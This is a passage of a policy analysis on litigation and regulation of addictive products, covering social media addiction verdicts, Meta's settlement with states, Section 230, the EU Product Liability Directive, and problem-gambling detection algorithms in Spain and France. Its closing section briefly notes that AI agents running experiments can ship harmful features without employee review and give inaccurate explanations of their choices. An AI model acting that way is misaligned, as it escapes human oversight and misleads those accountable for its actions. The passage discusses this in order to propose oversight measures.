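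The city still has to persuade a court that selling legal food can be a public nuisance, a claim traditionally used against problems such as pollution and blocked roads. Courts have disagreed about extending it to products. California courts held three companies liable for promoting lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson.

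Another discouraging decision for public bodies came recently from a California appeals court, which refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The ruling may matter less for San Francisco, because California law expressly allows city attorneys to sue over public nuisances. Federal court has been more favourable to schools. In February 2026, a judge in the Northern District of California refused to end a Kentucky school district's case without a trial (*Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

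### The social media trials

A young woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers, brought the first social media addiction case to reach an American jury.

She sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled shortly before the trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had already allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

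The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) lists the jury's questions about YouTube. Jurors first decided whether YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley. They then decided whether YouTube should have known that the platform was dangerous to minors, whether users would have missed the danger, and whether a reasonable company would have warned them. A substantial factor can be one cause among several, so Kaley did not have to show that the apps were the only cause of her depression and anxiety. The form had no question about whether she was addicted.

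On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question, each by ten votes to two, Good Morning America reports. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June. She found enough evidence that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in the harm, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley. Both companies plan to appeal.

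The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was partly about whether Meta had hidden information on child sexual exploitation, so it is weaker evidence of how juries view addictive design. In August, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a youth mental health fund.

The next Los Angeles test case went better for Meta. The plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta in July without any payment from it. Meta had argued that he opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor who supports strong legal protection for platforms, told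 the newspaper that neither outcome predicts much about the thousands of other cases, because both sides try to choose which ones reach a jury.

### What the appeals court decided about Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A claim that Instagram should have removed posts about extreme dieting would treat it as a publisher. A claim that it should not send notifications at night probably would not, because Instagram could stop sending them without checking anyone's posts. Recommendation systems are harder to classify because they are part of a platform's design but work by selecting users' content.

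In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let about 2,400 lawsuits against social media companies go ahead. News reports disagreed about whether the court had ruled on the companies' Section 230 defence. A summary of *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (Mion, 2026) states that the court rejected the defence, but *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it did not decide the issue.

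The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) shows that Stanciuc is right. The judges decided only whether Meta and TikTok could appeal before a trial. Companies normally have to wait for a final judgment, with a narrow exception for rulings that a later appeal could not correct. Meta argued that Section 230 protects companies from being put on trial at all, so an appeal after trial would come too late. The court held that the law is only a defence against liability, which a company can still raise on appeal after losing. It therefore dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction.

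Trial judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's earlier rulings remain in place for now. She decided that Section 230 blocks some claims about platform features, and called it "a fairly significant limitation". She doubted that the plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claims would survive but let them continue "for now".

Calling something a design flaw does not always get around Section 230. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out claims in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that Facebook's design had encouraged posts inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The harm there came from what people posted. Kaley's lawyers avoided this problem by focusing on features, and Judge Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content.

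Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that the August ruling will also make services of every size fight long and expensive lawsuits, even when a court would eventually dismiss them. Meta can afford this, but a small discussion forum might settle or close.

### The states' case against Meta

A group of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed features that drove compulsive use, had misled the public about the risks and had illegally collected data on children under 13. These claims relied on consumer protection and child privacy laws, so the states did not have to prove that Instagram had made a particular child ill. They did need to identify misleading statements. The Northern District of California's pretrial *Order Denying Defendant's Motion* (2026) notes that neither side had yet told the judge which statements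 were at issue.

The trial began on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The states also questioned the head of Instagram about "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app, and accused him of promoting it publicly although few teenagers used it (Michigan Public, 2026).

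Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
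- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which also needs a parent to lift it;
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default;
- no display of how many likes a post has received;
- the option of a feed that is not personalized.

An independent auditor with broad access to Meta's information will check compliance. That access could matter more than any single limit, because outsiders have rarely been able to see how a company optimizes its product.

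The payments are large, but Meta can afford them. It will spread them over ten years, so the full $17.1 billion comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. It will pay only about 70% of the total unless TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits, according to Route Fifty's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, but the Daily Journal reports that she worried about teenagers whose parents could not or would not monitor their accounts. The default limits will still apply to those teenagers, but an inattentive parent may lift them if asked.

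The settlement ended the trial before the jury decided whether Meta had broken the law. It resolves the states' claims under consumer protection laws and federal child privacy law, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

### Games and the fight over arbitration

Families have also sued Roblox, Microsoft and Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, for allegedly addicting children to video games. These cases are at an earlier stage. In mid-2026 a California judge was considering whether to send one of them to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide it instead of a judge or jury. Law360's *Roblox Addiction Judge Wonders 'Where We Are As A Society'* reports that the judge's quoted remark was about the state of the law on this question.

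Game companies often put arbitration clauses in the terms that players accept when they open an account. Under California law, children can generally cancel their contracts, which gives families an argument against these clauses. A company can reply that a parent accepted the terms, or that a child cannot reject the contract's obligations while continuing to play.

The outcome will affect who decides and what the public learns. Arbitration is usually private, and each side often gets less access to the other's documents than in court. If one family obtained records of a studio's experiments on playing time, other families might never hear of them. In the social media cases, by contrast, other plaintiffs, regulators and journalists can see the evidence presented in open court.

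Most game companies would get less help from Section 230 than Meta does, because they create their own levels and rewards. Roblox has a better argument, since its users build many of the games on its platform.

### How company records can prove causation

A game studio's records could provide evidence that Martinez lacked. Its logs record when a player started, how long each session lasted and which features were switched on. Its A/B tests measure how a feature affects players on average.

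Suppose a studio offers a random half of its 14-year-old players a reward for returning every day. Among those offered the reward, 5% play after midnight on most school nights, compared with 2% of the others. Because the studio chose the groups at random, the reward probably caused the difference. With $R$ = 5/2, the earlier formula gives 60%, so the reward more likely than not caused the habit in a late-night player who was offered it. The player's own log could strengthen his claim if it shows that he began playing at night in the week the reward appeared, or weaken it if he had already been doing so for a year.

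Real effects may be much smaller. In Electronic Arts' tests of hidden difficulty adjustment, total playing time rose by at most 9%. If the effect was the same for everyone, the system accounted for at most about 8% of each player's time in the adjusted group (9 ÷ 109). A plaintiff would need the studio's data on heavy players to show that the system affected them more than others.

Playing late is also not an illness, so the plaintiff would still need medical evidence that lost sleep or long hours of play had caused one, such as depression. The average effect of playing time on well-being appears to be small. Internal studies and emails can prove that a company knew about a risk, which matters for failure-to-warn claims and punitive damages, but that knowledge does not prove that the product harmed a particular person.

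R.K.C.'s case shows that logs can help defendants too. A jury would struggle to believe that 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram had seriously harmed him. A few minutes could matter if they exposed someone to something very disturbing, but that argument would shift the focus from design to content, where Section 230 gives platforms the most protection.

Food companies have few equivalent records. A shop's loyalty card may show that a household bought biscuits, but not who ate them. Diabetes also develops over years, so even a trial showing that people eat more of one recipe than another would be weak evidence that the recipe gave a particular customer diabetes.

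### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and courts will continue to apply the 1985 directive to older products. But a major update can count as a new product, so a game released in 2024 could come under the new rules if its studio substantially changes it.

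The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used online, which settles a question that American plaintiffs still have to argue. Packaged food is also a product. A betting app would be too, but a company could argue that an emailed bonus is marketing and not part of the app.

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Its preamble refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which includes gaming disorder and gambling disorder but not food addiction. A person with diabetes could still claim for the physical illness. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a gambler could not use it to recover lost bets alone.

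A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. A game that learned to keep children awake could therefore be defective even if it was harmless at launch.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

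- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
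- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a teenager with diagnosed gaming disorder sues a studio and presents his playing records and an expert's report. The court could order the studio to hand over records of its experiments on children. If the studio refused, the court would presume a defect, but the studio could still argue that the disorder began before he played the game.

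A studio that never tested for harm would have little to disclose, so the directive might help a claimant less than it appears to, unless a court found the case complex enough for the last presumption to apply. Courts have yet to decide whether a game is defective because it is too compelling, and they may not agree that people are entitled to expect a game that is easy to stop playing.

### Choice, speech and good products

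People choose to eat biscuits, play games and place bets, and most do so without serious harm. Companies can reasonably argue that courts should respect those choices and that parents share responsibility for what children do. This defence is strongest when an adult understands the risk. It is weaker for someone who started as a small child, as Kaley did, and for hidden systems such as matchmaking designed to stop people quitting. A court can also allow a claim but reduce the damages in proportion to the plaintiff's share of the blame.

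Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that video games are protected speech when it struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to children. A studio could argue that a game's difficulty and rewards are part of its expression. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* similarly objects to the Los Angeles verdict, arguing that the plaintiff's lawyers avoided free speech protections by treating the apps as defective goods.

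Platforms may have to choose between their two main defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that a feature that is the platform's own contribution should get less protection from Section 230 but more from the First Amendment. In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds and timed notifications for children unless a parent consents. The ruling is preliminary, but it casts doubt on that trade-off because it suggests that a company may not be able to defend every engagement feature as speech.

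Companies can also dispute the diagnosis, especially in cases about social media or food. This makes it harder for plaintiffs to find experts who agree, but a claim can still succeed. The jury in Kaley's case decided that design had contributed to depression and anxiety, both well-established conditions. Gaming and gambling plaintiffs can rely on recognized disorders, but they still have to show that the product caused or worsened them.

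Liability could also discourage companies from making products that do more good than harm, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefits. Suppose a million players would each value a new game feature at $10, and the studio would earn $1 from each. If the feature caused harm that courts valued at $3 million, its benefits would exceed its harm by $7 million, but the studio would lose $2 million by offering it. The studio might instead find a safer version or switch the feature off for people who showed signs of trouble. Product liability law is meant to encourage such changes. But if the studio could not predict what a jury would consider too compelling, it might drop the feature for everyone.

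## How regulators could detect harmful optimization

A regulator can examine a product, the people who use it, or the records of the company that made it.

| | Snack | Game | Betting bonus | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Recipe, texture, energy density | Odds, prices, notifications | Terms of the offer | How the company chose the design |
| Users' outcomes | How fast and how much people eat | Hours played, play after midnight | Deposits, losses, signs of lost control | Whether the product caused them |
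| Company's process | Scores used to rank recipes | Objectives and A/B tests | Data used to select customers | Harms the company never measured |

Gambling regulators have made the most progress on outcomes, because they can draw on betting companies' detailed records.

### How Spain and France look for problem gamblers

Spanish betting companies already have to look for risky gambling, but each uses its own criteria. DLA Piper's *Spanish Gambling Regulator works on a standardized mechanism* (2025) explains that the regulator, the DGOJ, found large differences between companies, so customers' protection depended on which site they used. The DGOJ now plans to make every company run the same detection model.

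Spain's plan had 60 variables in September 2025, according to SBC News' *DGOJ advances AI Gambling Risks Project on unclear timeline* (2025). ACMA puts the number at more than 60, including deposit patterns, session frequency and betting preferences. The latest draft has 48 variables. The regulator reopened its consultation on the plan in October 2026 after a data protection review (Tupikova, 2026, *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm*).

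Companies would run the system only in the first seven days of each month, on the previous 183 days of activity, although early accounts described it as real-time. If someone's gambling got out of control just after one check, the next might be five weeks away. Evans (2026), in *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation*, also reports that the first consultation raised concerns about the system's cost and accuracy.

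The model was trained on the gambling records of more than 500 people who agreed to share them, according to DGOJ (2026). If it flagged a customer, the company would have to tell them and apply protections such as restricting promotions or some payment methods.

France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, runs its own algorithm on data that companies send it continuously. The algorithm combines 23 indicators into a score and sorts players into four groups, from recreational to clearly excessive. ANJ (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 the algorithm flagged 600,000 people, 8.7% of registered players, as very likely problem gamblers. Companies identified only 89,000 in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024. Companies don't have to use the algorithm, but in 2027 the ANJ will be able to compare their counts with its own.

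The flagged players produced €1.2 billion of revenue, 60% of the total. That is about €2,000 each, compared with about €127 for each of the other players. Part of this gap arises because the algorithm gives higher scores to players who deposit often. In July 2026 the ANJ fined a leading betting company €500,000, about the revenue from 250 flagged players, for failing to identify high-risk players (Evans, 2026, *ANJ fines unnamed operator €500,000 for not identifying high-risk players*).

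### A published formula and how to beat it

The ANJ published its formula in ANJ's *Décision N°2026-118 du 19 mai 2026* (2026). One indicator looks for people chasing their losses. Whenever someone makes three deposits in a row within 24 hours, it adds

$$2\left(1 - \frac{t}{24}\right)$$

points, where $t$ is the number of hours between the first deposit and the third. Three deposits in 2 hours add 1.83 points, and three in 15 hours add 0.75.

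Another indicator divides a player's losses by their average deposit. Regulators don't know the player's income, so this ratio gives them a rough idea of how much the losses matter to that person. Someone who loses €600 in deposits of €50 has lost 12 times their average deposit.

Publishing the formula lets researchers check it, but it also shows companies how to lower the scores. If a company persuaded the same customer to deposit €200 at a time, a €600 loss would count as only three deposits, and fewer quick runs of deposits would add points for chasing, though the customer would be just as badly off. An optimizer set to reduce the number of flagged customers could find this method by itself. To catch it, the regulator could watch for companies whose average deposit rises while total losses stay the same.

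The formula also scores people separately at each company, so someone who spreads heavy gambling across three companies looks more moderate at each. Spain began to close this gap for deposits in October 2026, when it switched on a system that adds up each player's deposits across all licensed companies (Tupikova (2026), in *Spain Launches Cross-Operator Deposit Limit and Player Portal*). BOE's *Real Decreto 520/2026, de 24 de junio* (2026) provides the legal basis. A nationwide deposit limit, which doesn't require anyone to predict who has a problem, takes effect in March 2027 (Dawson (2026), in *Spain to introduce new online gambling deposit limits next March*).

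### How many flags would be wrong

Mindway AI sells a tool called GameScanner, which it says detects at least 87% of the cases that human experts would identify. Suppose a regulator runs a similar tool on a million accounts, and gambling is harming 2% of the account holders. Suppose also that the tool flags 87% of those people (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity, an invented figure here).

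| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17,400 | 49,000 | 66,400 |
| Not flagged | 2,600 | 931,000 | 933,600 |

Only 26% of the flagged people are being harmed. To raise that share to half, the tool would need a specificity of 98.2%. It also flags more than three times as many people as are harmed, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of how common problem gambling is. The ANJ similarly warns that it did not design its own algorithm to measure the exact number of problem gamblers.

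Whether 49,000 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged accounts. Suspending them all would be a serious mistake. Stopping their personalized bonuses would do much less damage, since bonuses targeted by an accurate uplift model go to people who will lose more than the bonus is worth. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each flag would take 16,600 hours, about a year's work for ten full-time staff.

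Mindway's figure also measures agreement with experts rather than confirmed harm, so it is not a true sensitivity. If experts could recognize 70% of harmed customers from their records, and the tool found 87% of those and nobody else, it would find 61% of all harmed customers. The experts and the tool would probably both miss someone who bets small amounts but cannot pay the rent.

Small samples add uncertainty. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 500 people, of whom 400 have no gambling problem, and measures a specificity of 95%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 97%, so the model could wrongly flag between about 28,000 and 70,000 accounts in a million. People who volunteer their gambling records may also differ from those who don't.

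### Whether detection helps anyone

Comparing a model's flags with players' own reports of harm is a better test than comparing them with experts' opinions. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, matched the questionnaire answers of 1,287 online casino players with their gambling records. But Michael Auer works for Neccton, which sells a detection tool, so the study is not independent validation. Fanatics Sportsbook uses Neccton's risk scores, and its head of responsible gaming told the Washington Examiner (*AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*) that the algorithm is proprietary and "we don't touch" it.

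The ANJ tested its algorithm against an established problem gambling questionnaire, under the supervision of a committee of academic researchers. That is a better arrangement, although the ANJ adopted the algorithm before publishing the detailed results.

*AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), a report for the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, reviews 68 studies covering 65 indicators of player risk. The number and size of deposits were among the best-supported indicators. The research gave little support for treating the use of tools such as betting limits as a warning sign, although official guidance often does so. The review could not include many commercial detection systems because their makers disclosed too little about how they work.

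Models can also become less accurate as people's behaviour changes, so a regulator would need to retest them regularly, especially after companies change their products. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) found this loss of accuracy in a review of 39 studies, nine about harm to gamblers and most of the rest about illegal gambling sites. Twenty-seven of the studies released no data or code.

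Identifying at-risk gamblers helps only if the intervention that follows works. Greo Evidence Insights' *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble* describes the evidence on AI-driven nudges as limited. The best reason to expect a benefit from restricting promotions is the Australian trial of opting out of betting messages, but no model had identified its participants as at risk.

A fall in flagged customers' gambling the following month is weak evidence that flagging them helped, because a model tends to flag people when their gambling is at its worst, and many would have cut down anyway. A randomized comparison avoids this problem. *The Efficacy of Three Modalities of Internet-Based Psychotherapy* describes a trial in which players on the gambling site Winamax were invited to take part as they opened a session. Winamax collected their gambling records at the start and after 6 and 12 weeks,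 a questionnaire measured harm, and the researchers analysed the data independently of the company.

A regulator could use the same design for flagged customers, randomly assigning some to get a warning and others to get both a warning and a block on promotions. Every flagged customer would get some protection, and comparing the two groups would show whether the block helped.

### Checking who gets the bonuses

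A detection tool can also show who receives a company's marketing. In the earlier example, 100 of a company's 1,000 customers had poor control over their gambling, and the company used an uplift model to send bonuses to 60 of them and to 90 of the other 900. A tool with the accuracy assumed above would flag 132 of the 1,000 customers. If its mistakes were unrelated to who got a bonus, 43% of the flagged customers would have received one, compared with 11% of the rest.

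The difference is obvious even though a third of the flags are wrong. The regulator would not need to see the company's code or know whether an uplift model, a simple rule or a marketing manager had chosen the customers. The French formula factors in bonuses added to players' accounts, so the ANJ may already have the data it needs.

A gap like this would give regulators good reason to demand the company's records, and perhaps to limit its bonuses whatever the cause. It would not prove that the company had targeted vulnerable people, since ordinary loyalty schemes also favour heavy gamblers.

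Making companies run detection models themselves carries a risk. Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, told the Washington Examiner that such models could be repurposed to find the users who respond most to promotions. Spain's plan would give every company a new list of at-risk customers each month. Marketing teams should be allowed to use that list only to exclude people from promotions. The regulator could check compliance by comparing bonuses before and after the system starts.

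### Experiment records and objectives

The most useful company records are those of A/B tests, because they can show that a feature caused a change in behaviour. A regulator could require companies to keep records of each test for several years, including the versions compared, the measurements, the results and what the company did next. Storing these records is cheap, but reading them all would take a lot of work because a large company may run thousands of tests. Inspectors could start with tests that involved children or substantially raised spending or playing time.

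The records should break results down by how heavily people used the product before a change, because a regulator who sees only the total cannot tell whether use rose among everyone or only among the heaviest users. Suppose a new feature raises total playing time by 6%. If everyone plays 6% longer, someone who played for an hour a day now plays for about 64 minutes. But if the heaviest 5% of players account for 30% of playing time, the same increase could come from them alone playing 20% longer, so that someone who played for five hours a day now plays for six.

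Companies could also measure harm directly by asking a random sample from each group whether they had lost sleep or had tried and failed to stop. To detect a rise from 3% to 4% in the share saying yes, a studio would need about 5,300 answers from each group. A large studio could easily collect that many, but a small one might not have enough players.

Harm can also build up from changes that each look trivial. Twenty updates that each raise playing time by 1% would together raise it by 22%. A company could detect this by withholding the updates from a random 1% of users for a year, then comparing their play, spending and well-being with everyone else's. Some companies already keep such groups to measure the long-term effect of their changes on revenue, so they would mainly need to add a measure of harm.

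Reporting objectives to the regulator would cost less, but the description has to be exact. An inspector can check for "expected extra losses per dollar of bonus", but "improving relevance" is too vague to check. Companies should report the formula, the data it uses and any limits on it. Shakeri thinks the crucial question about AI in gambling is "what objective we allow it to optimize". But even with an honest report, a regulator can't always judge harm from the objective alone, because an objective such as next-day return can be harmless in one game and harmful in another.

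In FECYT's *Uso de la evidencia para el análisis del riesgo algorítmico y fidelización*, Spain's gambling regulator, the DGOJ, also requests scientific advice on building a framework to evaluate how companies segment customers, predict their behaviour and optimize their loyalty. The request does not itself give inspectors access to company systems.

### Outside audits and test accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission can make them explain how they designed and tested their algorithms, and approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to the public. A platform can ask for changes to a data request that would expose trade secrets. Few betting companies or game studios fall under these rules, but a gambling regulator could ask lawmakers for similar powers.

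An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep the company happy. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company. The auditor could work on the company's own systems and report only the findings, so that code and customer records would not leave the company.

Investigators can also create accounts and see how a company treats them. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used automated accounts to study how the time each account spent on a video affected TikTok's recommendations. The method doesn't require the company's cooperation, but results from one account are weak evidence. A regulator could have one group of accounts bet late at night and another bet the same amounts at midday. If 40% of the night accounts and 20% of the midday accounts would normally get a bonus, about 80 accounts in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

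To use test accounts on betting sites, a regulator would need money to bet with and legal authority to use test identities, because the sites check who their customers are. Companies might also learn to recognize the test accounts and treat them better than real customers, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Test accounts could reveal differences in treatment, but not whether that treatment harms people.

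### Timing people as they eat

For food, a regulator would have to run tests of its own. It could give volunteers the same breakfast, serve them a large portion of a product at lunch, time them and weigh what they leave. The rate at which they take in energy is

$$\text{kcal per minute} = \text{grams per minute} \times \text{kcal per gram}$$

A test that measured only how many grams people eat per minute could flag the wrong product. Suppose people eat a vegetable soup at 60 g a minute and a soft biscuit at 15 g a minute. If the soup has 0.5 kcal per gram and the biscuit has 5, the soup provides 30 kcal a minute and the biscuit 75.

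The number of volunteers a test needs depends on how much people vary from one meal to the next. Suppose the difference in how quickly a person eats two foods has a standard deviation of 30%. Detecting an average difference of 20% would then take about 18 people, each eating both foods. If the difference in how much they eat has a standard deviation of 150 kcal, detecting an average difference of 50 kcal would take about 70 people. A regulator could therefore use the quick timing test to choose products for the larger test of how much people eat.

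These tests would be affordable for best-selling snacks, but not for every product in a supermarket. They would work better as a screen than as a legal limit. A single lunch doesn't show whether people compensate by eating less at dinner, and some foods should be easy to eat, such as meals for frail older people who struggle to get enough calories. The test would be most useful when a company changes a popular recipe. If volunteers ate much more of the new version than the old one, the regulator could ask what score the company had used to choose it.

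### What regulators and customers need to know

Customers need facts they can act on, such as the real price of a loot box or a notice that a bonus was chosen using their betting history. They would get little from a thousand pages of A/B test results, and publishing those results could do harm, since competitors would learn which features are hardest to resist.

Regulators need the details, but they can keep them confidential and publish only summaries. For example, a gambling regulator could publish the share of each company's bonuses that went to flagged customers. This would let journalists and investors compare companies while revealing little about how each company's model works.

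Privacy is harder to protect than trade secrets, because a list of probable problem gamblers would be valuable to blackmailers and unlicensed casinos. Spain's plan leaves the analysis with the companies, so no central list is needed, but the regulator has to trust them to run the model properly. France's approach lets the regulator check for itself, but it needs a central database of people's gambling that would do great damage if it leaked. Replacing names with codes would help, though someone who knew when a person had made a few large deposits might still identify that person.

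### Intent when a model finds the feature

Emails may show why a person designed a harmful feature, but there may be no written explanation if a model found it. Suppose a game studio uses a model to choose when to send notifications, with the objective of getting more players to return the next day. The model learns that some 14-year-olds return most reliably if they get a message at 2 a.m. No employee asked for night-time messages or mentioned children, and the code contains only the objective.

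Experiment records can still show what the studio knew and when. If a test shows that the messages make more children play after midnight, and the studio releases the feature anyway, it has chosen to keep a feature that it knows makes children lose sleep. A regulator can prove that without showing that anyone wanted children to sleep less.

AI agents that run experiments by themselves make harmful optimization harder to detect, because a test may start and finish without any employee seeing the result. The agents' logs would help, but an agent's explanation of why it chose a feature may be wrong and is not evidence of what managers intended. A regulator could require a named employee to approve any change that affects children or substantially raises spending, so that a person has to look at the results.

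The studio could avoid this by never measuring how late children play, and the regulator would then have to argue about what the studio should have foreseen. Requiring studios to measure a short list of harms would be simpler to enforce, because a studio with no figures for late-night play would already have broken the rule.
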